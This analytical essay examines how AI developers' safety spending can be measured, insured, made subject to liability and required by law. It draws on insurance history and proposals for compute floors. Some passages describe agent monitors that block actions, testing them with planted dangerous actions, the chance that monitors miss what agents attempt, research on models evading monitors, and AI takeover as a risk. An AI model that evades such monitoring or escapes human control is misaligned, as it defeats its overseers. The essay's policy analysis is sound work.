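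The benefit of the delay also depends on what Anthropic does with the time. The company said it wanted to improve security and alignment. If that work makes the next model much harder to steal, even a delay of two or three days could be valuable. A much longer delay might only postpone the danger if the work achieves little.

### Why the share of compute can mislead

Very different levels of safety effort can produce the same share of research compute. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on safety, and each safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as a capability researcher. Safety then gets 20 percent of the researchers but only 5.9 percent of the research compute. Anthropic's 6 percent would be consistent with such a company, but also with one where only 6 percent of researchers work on safety and everyone uses the same amount of compute.

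The share can also rise without any increase in safety work. If a third of a developer's research compute sat idle during a training delay and safety researchers kept using the same amount, their share of the compute in use would rise from 6 to 9 percent. A more extreme case occurred at OpenAI between July 20 and August 6, when most of the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI was responding to a serious failure, but a snapshot of that work in those weeks would have made it look extraordinarily devoted to safety.

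There is no reason to expect the share of spending that goes to safety to show how far risk has fallen. A rise from 6 to 7 percent could pay for a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, which may cost almost nothing to run, or for an expensive experiment that shows only that a promising idea doesn't work. That negative result can be worth having, but it doesn't make this year's models any safer.

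Anthropic's figures on its own AI agents come somewhat closer to measuring protection. IT之家 reports that the company's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. These figures show that the monitors are doing something. But the low rate of blocked actions is ambiguous in the same way as ten quiet years, because it could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of what they try.

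A developer could get better evidence by having staff plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor catches. Repeating the test with monitoring that used 5, 10 and 20 percent extra compute would show roughly how much each additional dollar improved detection, at least for the kinds of misbehavior the staff could think of. Gordon and Loeb had to assume this relationship between spending and protection.

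For now, outsiders also have to take most of these numbers on trust. Lifland argues that an auditor would have to check that the compute it can see is used as the company says, and that the company has no undisclosed compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

Access may not be enough if evaluators can't publish what they find. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company has a legitimate reason to keep its research methods secret. It would have a weaker reason to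 hide how much compute its safety team receives, though a detailed breakdown could also reveal something about those methods.

The published cases are also a selected sample, because Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and both had reasons to want the public to see them acting responsibly. If another developer quietly halved its safety team's compute after a year without incidents, it would have no reason to publish that. The published cases are good evidence that a developer can pause training or pay for expensive monitoring without going out of business, but they can't be used to estimate how often developers decide not to.

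## Insurance and liability

An insurer that covered an AI developer's accidents would have its own reason to check whether the developer had halved its safety team. It would also charge an annual premium, so the developer would start paying for a disaster before one happened. Compulsory insurance might therefore increase prevention spending at a company that ignores rare losses or is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it would owe. In practice, insurers' effect on harm has ranged from large reductions to almost none.

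### How a premium can lead to prevention

The company in the earlier example could suffer a $100 million breach. If it is liable for all of the damage but owns only $40 million, its cheapest option is to spend nothing on prevention. The table shows what happens if a new law requires it to insure the full $100 million and insurers charge exactly the expected loss. It compares an insurer that can see the company's precautions with one that can't, and so charges every company as if it took none. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

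| Prevention spending | Premium if the insurer sees precautions | Spending plus that premium | Flat premium | Spending plus flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 21 |

If the premium falls as the company takes more precautions, the company does best by spending $3 million on them, which is also the best budget for society. If the premium is flat, it does best by spending nothing, because the insurer will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. The company would not buy either policy voluntarily, since going without insurance costs it only an expected $6 million a year.

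Insurers often try to reduce moral hazard with a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Under the flat premium, the first $3 million of prevention would be worthwhile only if the deductible exceeded $60 million, which is more than this company has.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several other tools. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular precaution, inspect its premises, or reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. Insurers also pay for research into prevention. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and car insurers fund crash tests.

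*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites anesthesia as a success for medical insurers. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled records of malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got premium cuts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment improved over the same period, so the program probably explains only part of the decline. The program also depended on a large supply of past claims, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

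### Why insurers may not reduce risk

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million, and each policyholder has a 1 percent chance of a loss each year. The expected payout is $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the insurer will owe more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the policyholders use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. If keeping $10 billion available costs 5 percent a year, the insurer has to collect another $500 million in annual premiums, five times the expected loss. Shared faults are a realistic worry because three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments.

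Missing data is another obstacle. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and adjusting prices as claims come in. That can't work for a catastrophe, so they tend to stay out or exclude the risk.

Insurers can make the same mistake as their policyholders. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, although earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, so at least one of the two prices must have been badly wrong.

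Insurers have done better with rare dangers they had already thought about. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since researchers have already described many of the possible catastrophes, although estimating their probability is much harder.

A liability insurer may also find it cheaper to make harm harder to prove in court than to prevent it. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail and therefore favors strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Hiding evidence of carelessness is more valuable under a negligence rule, because the company pays only if it took too little care.

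### Leaks from underground fuel tanks

A study of underground fuel tanks by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) is among the best evidence that insurance premiums can lead to prevention. US law requires tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Many states created funds to cover this cost, usually financed by fees or fuel taxes that were the same for safe and unsafe tanks. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak, such as old ones.

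Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance in the 1990s, while some other states kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimated that the switch reduced the number of tank leaks by more than 20 percent, or more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Leaks seem to have fallen mainly because owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they leaked.

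Some of the decline could be in reporting rather than in leaks, because a fund that pays for cleanup encourages owners to report leaks, while an owner with private insurance may fear that a report will raise the premium.

Trout cites this study as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution. But $400 million across 3,000 leaks is only about $130,000 each, so most of these leaks were ordinary claims. Insurers can learn from thousands of earlier leaks how much a tank's age matters. The study therefore supports risk-based premiums where losses are common, but it is much weaker evidence about disasters that have never happened.

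### Cyber insurance

Insurers have had less success with computer security. In the 2022 book *Cyberinsurance Policy*, Josephine Wolff argues that decades of cyber insurance have done little to make companies more secure, partly because insurers lacked good data on which precautions work. Daniel Schwarcz and Wolff reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper on what this history means for AI. Cyber premiums depend heavily on things an insurer can check easily, such as a company's size and industry. A company can't lower its premium much by improving its security if the insurer can't measure the improvement.

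Insurance may even make it harder to learn from a breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often steer companies toward lawyers who then supervise the investigation, so that its findings stay out of court. The lawyers may tell the investigators not to write a full report, to avoid creating evidence. Other companies then can't learn what went wrong, and the insurer may not learn much either.

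Cyber insurers have made money. They paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and Trout takes this as evidence that they price the overall risk well. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because property policies covered much of the $3 billion that NotPetya cost insurers. In any case, an insurer that prices the average company's risk correctly can profit without making any company safer.

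After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised premiums, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread this precaution much earlier if they had competed less hard for customers. If so, the insurers' own prevention efforts were largely a reaction to losses.

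### Nuclear operators that police each other

Electric utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accident data. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, limited their liability and committed the government to help cover larger losses. Insurers shared the risk through a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers.

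Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear plant's operator must buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total available for compensation to about $15.5 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how other companies run their plants. The Act caps operators' liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

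American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants it insures and charges more for those with worse results. Its ratings agree reasonably well with the federal regulator's. A 1981 analysis of premiums implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. This may be partly because premiums include profit and a margin for uncertainty, which make the implied risk look higher.

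After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect each one. The operators also insured their plants against damage through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual linked premiums to the institute's inspection results, so a bad report could cost a company money. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, describes the industry.

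The danger does seem to have fallen. US plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a core melting. At a rate of one melt per 400 reactor-years, the chance of that would be only about 1 in 20,000. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell from these figures how much the mutual and the inspections contributed.

AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy, even though there are few of them. Most utilities had their own territories, so they lost few customers by showing a reactor to another company's engineers. A frontier AI developer that let a competitor's staff inspect its training methods might lose its lead. A similar worry led Anthropic to redact parts of METR's report.

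### What insurers will cover now

Much of the insurance for AI accidents comes from policies that don't mention AI. As of March 2026, these accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Many insurers are now trying to drop this exposure. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms.

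An exclusion can make a solvent company more careful, because the company once again has to pay for its own accidents. But the insurer no longer has a reason to check the company's precautions, and a victim may get nothing if the company can't pay.

A few insurers sell new policies that explicitly cover AI failures, such as false statements by chatbots, data leaks and copyright violations. These policies are expensive, often narrow, and pay at most $50 million. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

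When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

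Companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But the point about capacity is well founded. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have less than $20 billion of cover in total. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

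*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than such a disaster could cause. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

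Trout argues that insurance could still make frontier AI safer if governments required the right kind. According to Trout, insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and insurers improve precautions enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

For the first step, Trout relies less on the judgment-proof problem than other supporters of compulsory insurance do. The largest technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. In 2025 Trout thought such a bill might bankrupt several AI startups, though possibly not Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. But a disaster could do far more harm than insurers could cover. Anthropic's money would cover only about 13 percent of a $1 trillion disaster, so the judgment-proof problem remains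 for the worst cases.

Trout puts more weight on competition, which does little to reward a developer for preventing a rare catastrophe. Rivals can copy its safety research, and they would share the reputational damage if it caused a disaster. Founders of fast-growing startups also tend to be overconfident. An insurer has no stake in which developer wins, and it would lose money by being as optimistic as the founders.

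The second step depends on conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large policyholders instead of many small ones | Yes |
| So much at stake that the insurer can't wait for claims data | Only if the law requires large policies |
| A specialized insurer, ideally a mutual | None yet for catastrophes |
| Clear and strict liability | No, there is almost no case law |
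| A danger that changes slowly | No |
| Accidents rather than deliberate attacks | Only some of the risks |

Trout's proposed mandate would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover each for specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive has no independent reason to demand more care. A mandate that required $100 million of cover from many businesses and allowed exclusions would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and give each policy less attention.

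Insurers probably would not offer $2 billion voluntarily. The insurers Trout spoke to would charge about 6 to 10 percent of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Governments should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit of any safety research it paid for. This arrangement would need strict liability. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low.

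The premium might have little effect on a developer's safety budget. At 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a 20 percent discount for good precautions would save at most $40 million. That is under 3 percent of the roughly $1.4 billion a year that Anthropic's safety compute may cost. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, because a developer without cover could not legally operate. A mutual might hesitate to refuse one of its owners, but the other owners would have a reason to support refusal because they would have to pay for any disaster that company caused.

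Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI developer from a more dangerous one. Trout agrees that this would be hard but replies that the government would face the same problem. Even a crude premium based on how widely a company's models are used would discourage the company from expanding too fast. Another objection is that private inspections could give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise.

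### Insuring the businesses that use AI agents

Trout and colleagues' 2026 proposal for an "AI insurance stack" mainly concerns the many businesses that use AI agents or build products with them. They think a single business could get billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate first. Insurers would need, among other things, a shared database of incidents, common technical standards and clear policy wording.

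Insurers would set premiums partly by testing the agents, for example by measuring how often they make things up or by trying to trick them into leaking data. This is sensible because there is no track record of claims to rely on, though the tests could miss dangers that nobody thought of.

The proposal would have less influence on the companies that develop the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in such a model, because one fault could affect thousands of policyholders. The exclusion protects insurers, but it also reduces the discount a business gets for choosing a safer model, so developers have less reason to offer safer models. For the largest catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest a government-supported mutual insurer for developers, much as Trout did in 2025.

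Many of the people behind the proposal could profit from it. Trout and three of the other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or for insurance brokers. Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 paper. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also took part, though not every author endorses every claim. The underwriting company produced the most promotional number, an estimate that about $200 billion of US economic output depends on good AI insurance. It made the estimate by taking an International Monetary Fund forecast and changing a score for how ready the US is for AI, so the result depends heavily on how large a change it assumed. Trout and the other authors are more candid about insurability, which they think is getting worse because the largest possible losses are growing faster than AI agents are becoming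 reliable.

### Making smaller accidents pay for larger risks

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who also worked on the insurance proposal, suggests a different approach to harms too large for anyone to pay. In the 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a harm, courts should make the developer pay compensation for the actual harm plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

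Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. If the developer can expect to pay only after the smaller accident, the punitive damages needed to make it bear the whole expected loss are

$1 billion / 0.05 = $20 billion.

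A $200 million precaution that halves both risks would save the developer only $1.25 million in expected compensation under ordinary liability. With the punitive damages, the expected saving rises to about $501 million, so the precaution becomes worth paying for. The developer would also have a reason to take near misses seriously instead of feeling reassured by them.

The hardest part is estimating the probability of the catastrophe. If the court thought it was 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $200 billion, which is more than Anthropic has on hand, so the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil would also require liability insurance, preferably insurance that pays only after a developer's own assets run out, which limits moral hazard. But no insurer is likely to cover $200 billion, and some US states don't allow insurance for punitive damages.

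Developers might also prevent the wrong accidents. A filter that halved the risk of the smaller accident but did nothing about the catastrophe would save the developer as much money as one that also made the catastrophe less likely. Weil proposes imposing the largest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Courts would have to judge which accidents those are, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

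American law is another obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior. Legislatures could change that rule, but the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 400 times the compensation.

Such large damages would also give a developer a strong reason to hide a small accident or settle with the victims secretly. Reducing the chance of a court case from 5 percent to 2.5 percent this way would save the developer as much as halving the danger.

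## Required minimum spending on safety

A minimum spending rule, or floor, requires a developer to devote at least a set share of its resources to safety. Unlike punitive damages, it applies before any accident, and no court or insurer first has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the rule covers every competitor, a developer doesn't fall behind by complying. That could matter a good deal, since Anthropic expects its own compute figures would change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. But someone has to choose the share, and regulators have to be able to verify that the resources went to safety.

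### Where the proposed numbers come from

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that, given the stakes, funding for safety should be comparable to funding for capabilities. They did not calculate what a third would buy or explain why a quarter would be too little.

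The AI Futures Project has suggested two minimums that would apply together. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give the example of a developer that must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example of a developer under no restrictions. So these rules would mainly slow capability research. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the minimums accordingly.

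In November, two of the same authors, Larsen and Dean, proposed capping capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for 25 percent of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index combines many test results into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. ptd considers 25 percent far too little for AI that close to surpassing experts, but hopes that companies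 might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

These proposals use different totals. To make them comparable, the table treats budgets as compute and assumes that research takes 60 percent of it, except under the AI Futures Project's minimums, where research can take at most 30 percent.

| Proposal or estimate | Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
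| A third of research budgets | 33% | 20% |
| 25% for safety and 70% for customers | 83% or more | 25% or more |
| 25% of compute at a score of 205 | 42% | 25% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a week in July 2026 | 6% | 3.6% |

A third sounds like the most demanding of the three proposals, but it would give safety the smallest share of a developer's total compute.

### Does nuclear power support 25 percent?

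ptd took the 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety measures often account for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, even at the low end. The score of 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. Chernobyl did about $700 billion of damage, and ptd counts the 2026 theft of roughly $3 billion to $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. If danger doubles with every 5 points, going from 169 to 205 multiplies it by 147. A loss of $3 billion to $6 billion would then become one of $440 billion to $880 billion, about the size of Chernobyl.

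ptd admits that the doubling is heavily simplified. It comes from a rule of thumb about how long a task AI can complete, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the loss at 205 would be only $36 billion to $73 billion. Security experts also disagree about how much the Binance thieves needed AI.

Nuclear regulators decide what a plant must be able to withstand, not how much its builders must spend on safety. Builders spend roughly 25 percent because that is what it costs to meet the requirements. A new design that met them more cheaply would have a lower share and be just as safe. So even if a model that scored 205 were as dangerous as a nuclear plant, that wouldn't mean its developer should spend the same share on safety. The nuclear example is a better argument for regulating results than for regulating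 spending.

The two kinds of spending also differ because much of the money at a nuclear plant pays for equipment that engineers know how to build and test, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, while much of a developer's safety compute goes to research that may not produce anything useful. The proposed minimum also depends on which industry is used for comparison. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that clinical trials account for about two-thirds of drug companies' direct spending on developing a new drug. The trials also test whether the drug works, so not all of that is safety spending, but someone who started from medicine could easily have proposed 50 percent.

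### Spending-share rules in other industries

Since 2014, India has required companies above a certain size or profit to spend 2 percent of their average profits on social projects, such as schools and health care. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018) compared companies covered by the rule with companies that were not. Covered companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more cut back.

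Companies may have cut back because social spending no longer made them look unusually generous once the law required it of everyone. Managers may also have assumed that 2 percent was enough because the law set that figure. Some of the decline could be ordinary fluctuation, because a company that spends an exceptionally large amount one year will often spend less the next.

The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose three developers devote 6, 6 and 30 percent of their research compute to safety, and a new minimum of 20 percent leads all of them to devote exactly that share. The average rises from 14 to 20 percent, but the most careful developer cuts its safety work by a third. If that developer also has the most capable models, total risk might increase.

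Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or 85 percent for large employers' plans, and refund any shortfall to customers. Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone (2019) found that insurers below the threshold paid out more in medical claims, almost exactly enough to reach it, and did not lower premiums as the rule's supporters had hoped. Claims rose by 7 percent in the individual market and by 2 percent in the group market.

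An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims has to refund $10, which leaves it $20. If it pays $80, it still keeps $20, so it has no reason to resist when a hospital asks for $10 more. Some of the extra money may have paid for care that patients needed, but an insurer could also meet the requirement by paying higher prices for the same care.

A minimum on safety spending would give AI companies a similar incentive to let safety work become more expensive, and regulators would find the excess harder to detect than in insurance. An insurer has a bill for each treatment, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether a safety experiment needed 1,000 chips or could have used 100.

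### A developer at 6 percent under a 20 percent floor

Suppose the law requires developers to devote 20 percent of their research compute to safety, and one developer now devotes 6 percent. Out of every 100 units of compute, 6 go to safety research and 94 to capability research or projects that serve both purposes. The table shows several ways the developer could report 20 percent.

| What the developer does | Reported safety share | Effective safety work | Work that advances capabilities |
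|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% | 6 | 94 |
| Moves 14 units to new safety research | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Reclassifies 14 units of existing work | 20% | 6 | 94 |
| Gives the safety team 14 units, but uses half of them for capability work | 20% | 13 | 87 |
| Lets the safety team do the same work with 14 more units | 20% | 6 | 80 |

Moving 14 units to safety would cost about $3.4 billion a year, based on a rough estimate of $24 billion a year for Anthropic's research compute. To be worth that to society, it would have to lower the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.34 percentage points. Meeting the target by relabeling existing work as safety would cost almost nothing, but it would not prevent any harm.

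A company can hide capability work inside a safety team without much dishonesty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A manager who must give the safety team more compute will naturally prefer projects that also improve the product.

If a lab wastes compute to meet a spending minimum, it at least has less for capability research, which may slow the race a little. A cap on capability research would do that more directly, and customers could use the freed compute.

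Growth in compute would make even honest compliance easier than the table suggests. If the developer's research compute grew by 17.5 percent and all of the increase went to safety, safety's share would reach 20 percent and capability research would keep its original 94 units. If compute doubles every six months, that growth takes about six weeks. Both kinds of research could then grow at the same rate, so a 20 percent floor would put capability research only about six weeks behind where it would have been.

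It also matters whether the law counts monitoring as safety spending. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute the new system covers. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its compute for research and 40 percent for customers, and 6 percent of the research compute goes to safety. If it added monitoring that required extra compute equal to 20 percent of all customer use, and the law counted that, safety's share of total compute would rise from 3.6 to about 11 percent.

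There is a good case for counting monitoring toward a required minimum, because it can stop harm now. But a developer could then meet much of the minimum without doing any more research on controlling future models. If the law didn't count monitoring, a developer would have a reason to spend less on it and more on whatever did count.

### Deciding what counts, and checking it

Westover and Sheffield try to define capability work so that limiting it would slow AI progress, companies could not escape the limit by redescribing their projects, and reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a developer does as capability work would meet these requirements, but a strict limit would then leave little compute for safety research or for outside customers, whose access spreads power and information about what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt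 some categories, including narrowly defined safety work and product development, and suggest removing one or both of these exemptions if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies.

Their definition also ignores activities that need very little compute. This makes sense for a cap, because small jobs barely affect the total. But under a floor, even a very useful safety project would count for almost nothing if it needed little compute, while a failed project that used a lot would help the developer meet its target.

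A strict definition of safety spending makes it harder to relabel other work as safety, but it discourages projects that improve both safety and capability. For example, training a model to admit when it has failed at a task makes it safer and more useful. If auditors classify that training as capability work, a developer that has not yet met its required minimum has a reason to replace it with a project that clearly counts, even one that would do less for safety.

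Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgments by requiring publication. A developer could count almost any research toward its safety minimum, but it would have to publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. If it used the compute to improve its models, competitors could copy the improvements. This is probably the best answer to hidden capability work, but published advances could speed up the whole industry, and some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as work on how a model could evade its monitors. Each exception the law allows for dangerous work would also give developers another way to hide valuable capability work.

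Larsen and Dean describe how an auditor could check a developer's figures. The developer would log every job on its chips, including which person or AI agent started it, how many hours of chip time it used and, for research, which code and data were involved. The developer would also convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how many were idle. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the result.

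In one test, the developer would describe perhaps 30 of the projects it counts as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A project that used 10 percent of the compute counted as non-capability work would have a 96 percent chance of appearing in the sample. One that used 1 percent would have only a 26 percent chance, so a developer could still hide capability work by splitting it into many small projects. Someone would also have to recognize any disguised project that did appear in the sample.

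Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic version of this audit robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the developer tried hard to deceive them. Nobody has yet tested this at a developer that wanted to cheat. Larsen and Dean worry most about misclassified work and computing done outside the company. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because employees under pressure to meet a target may describe their projects generously.

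If the 6 percent error is a share of total compute, auditors could detect a large shift of compute to safety, but they couldn't reliably enforce an increase from 4 to 6 percent. A developer that reported using 25 percent of its compute for safety might be using 19 percent, which is still far above what Anthropic reported. But the error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, which would be 3.6 percent of total compute on the assumptions above.

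### Who should give up the compute?

When a safety floor requires a developer to use more compute for safety, the developer can take it from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice for a developer that, at full speed, uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, capability, *F*, takes 18 months to rise from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. The pace of progress, *u*, is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute slows progress by 29 percent.

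Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, occurs if it hasn't already:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*u*]*e*^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having AI at a given level of capability for another month. The term *k*(*F*)*u* is the danger of making it more capable, which depends on how far capability advances. Slower development therefore leaves the total from the second term unchanged but increases exposure to the first. The last factor makes slowing down worthwhile, because safety knowledge has more time to grow before dangerous capabilities arrive. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard from then on. In Gan's main case, a developer at full speed adds that much to *S* about every eight months.

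The probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard summed over that period. If *H* is 1.39, the probability is 75 percent.

If the compute comes from customers, every capability arrives on the same date as before, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their compute, but they wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when that research reaches its goal. Gan finds that taking a percentage point of compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

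Whether to take compute for safety from customers alone or also from capability research depends mainly on how much of the compute released at the end customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump from 45 to 95 percent, so delaying that increase would be a large loss, and it is better to take the compute from customers now. If they could use none of it, delay would matter little, and capability research should contribute too. In the main case, taking compute from customers alone is better when their eventual share would be above 63.5 percent.

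Actual accounts may support the opposite conclusion from the main case. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. With that split, capability research is a cheaper source of extra safety compute than customers are, even if customers could eventually use all the compute taken from research. A developer free to choose might still take the compute from customers to avoid losing ground to its rivals.

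In the model's main case, the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, this loss is enough to raise safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent. The increase speeds up safety learning by only 36 percent, because Gan assumes that half of the original learning requires no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns.

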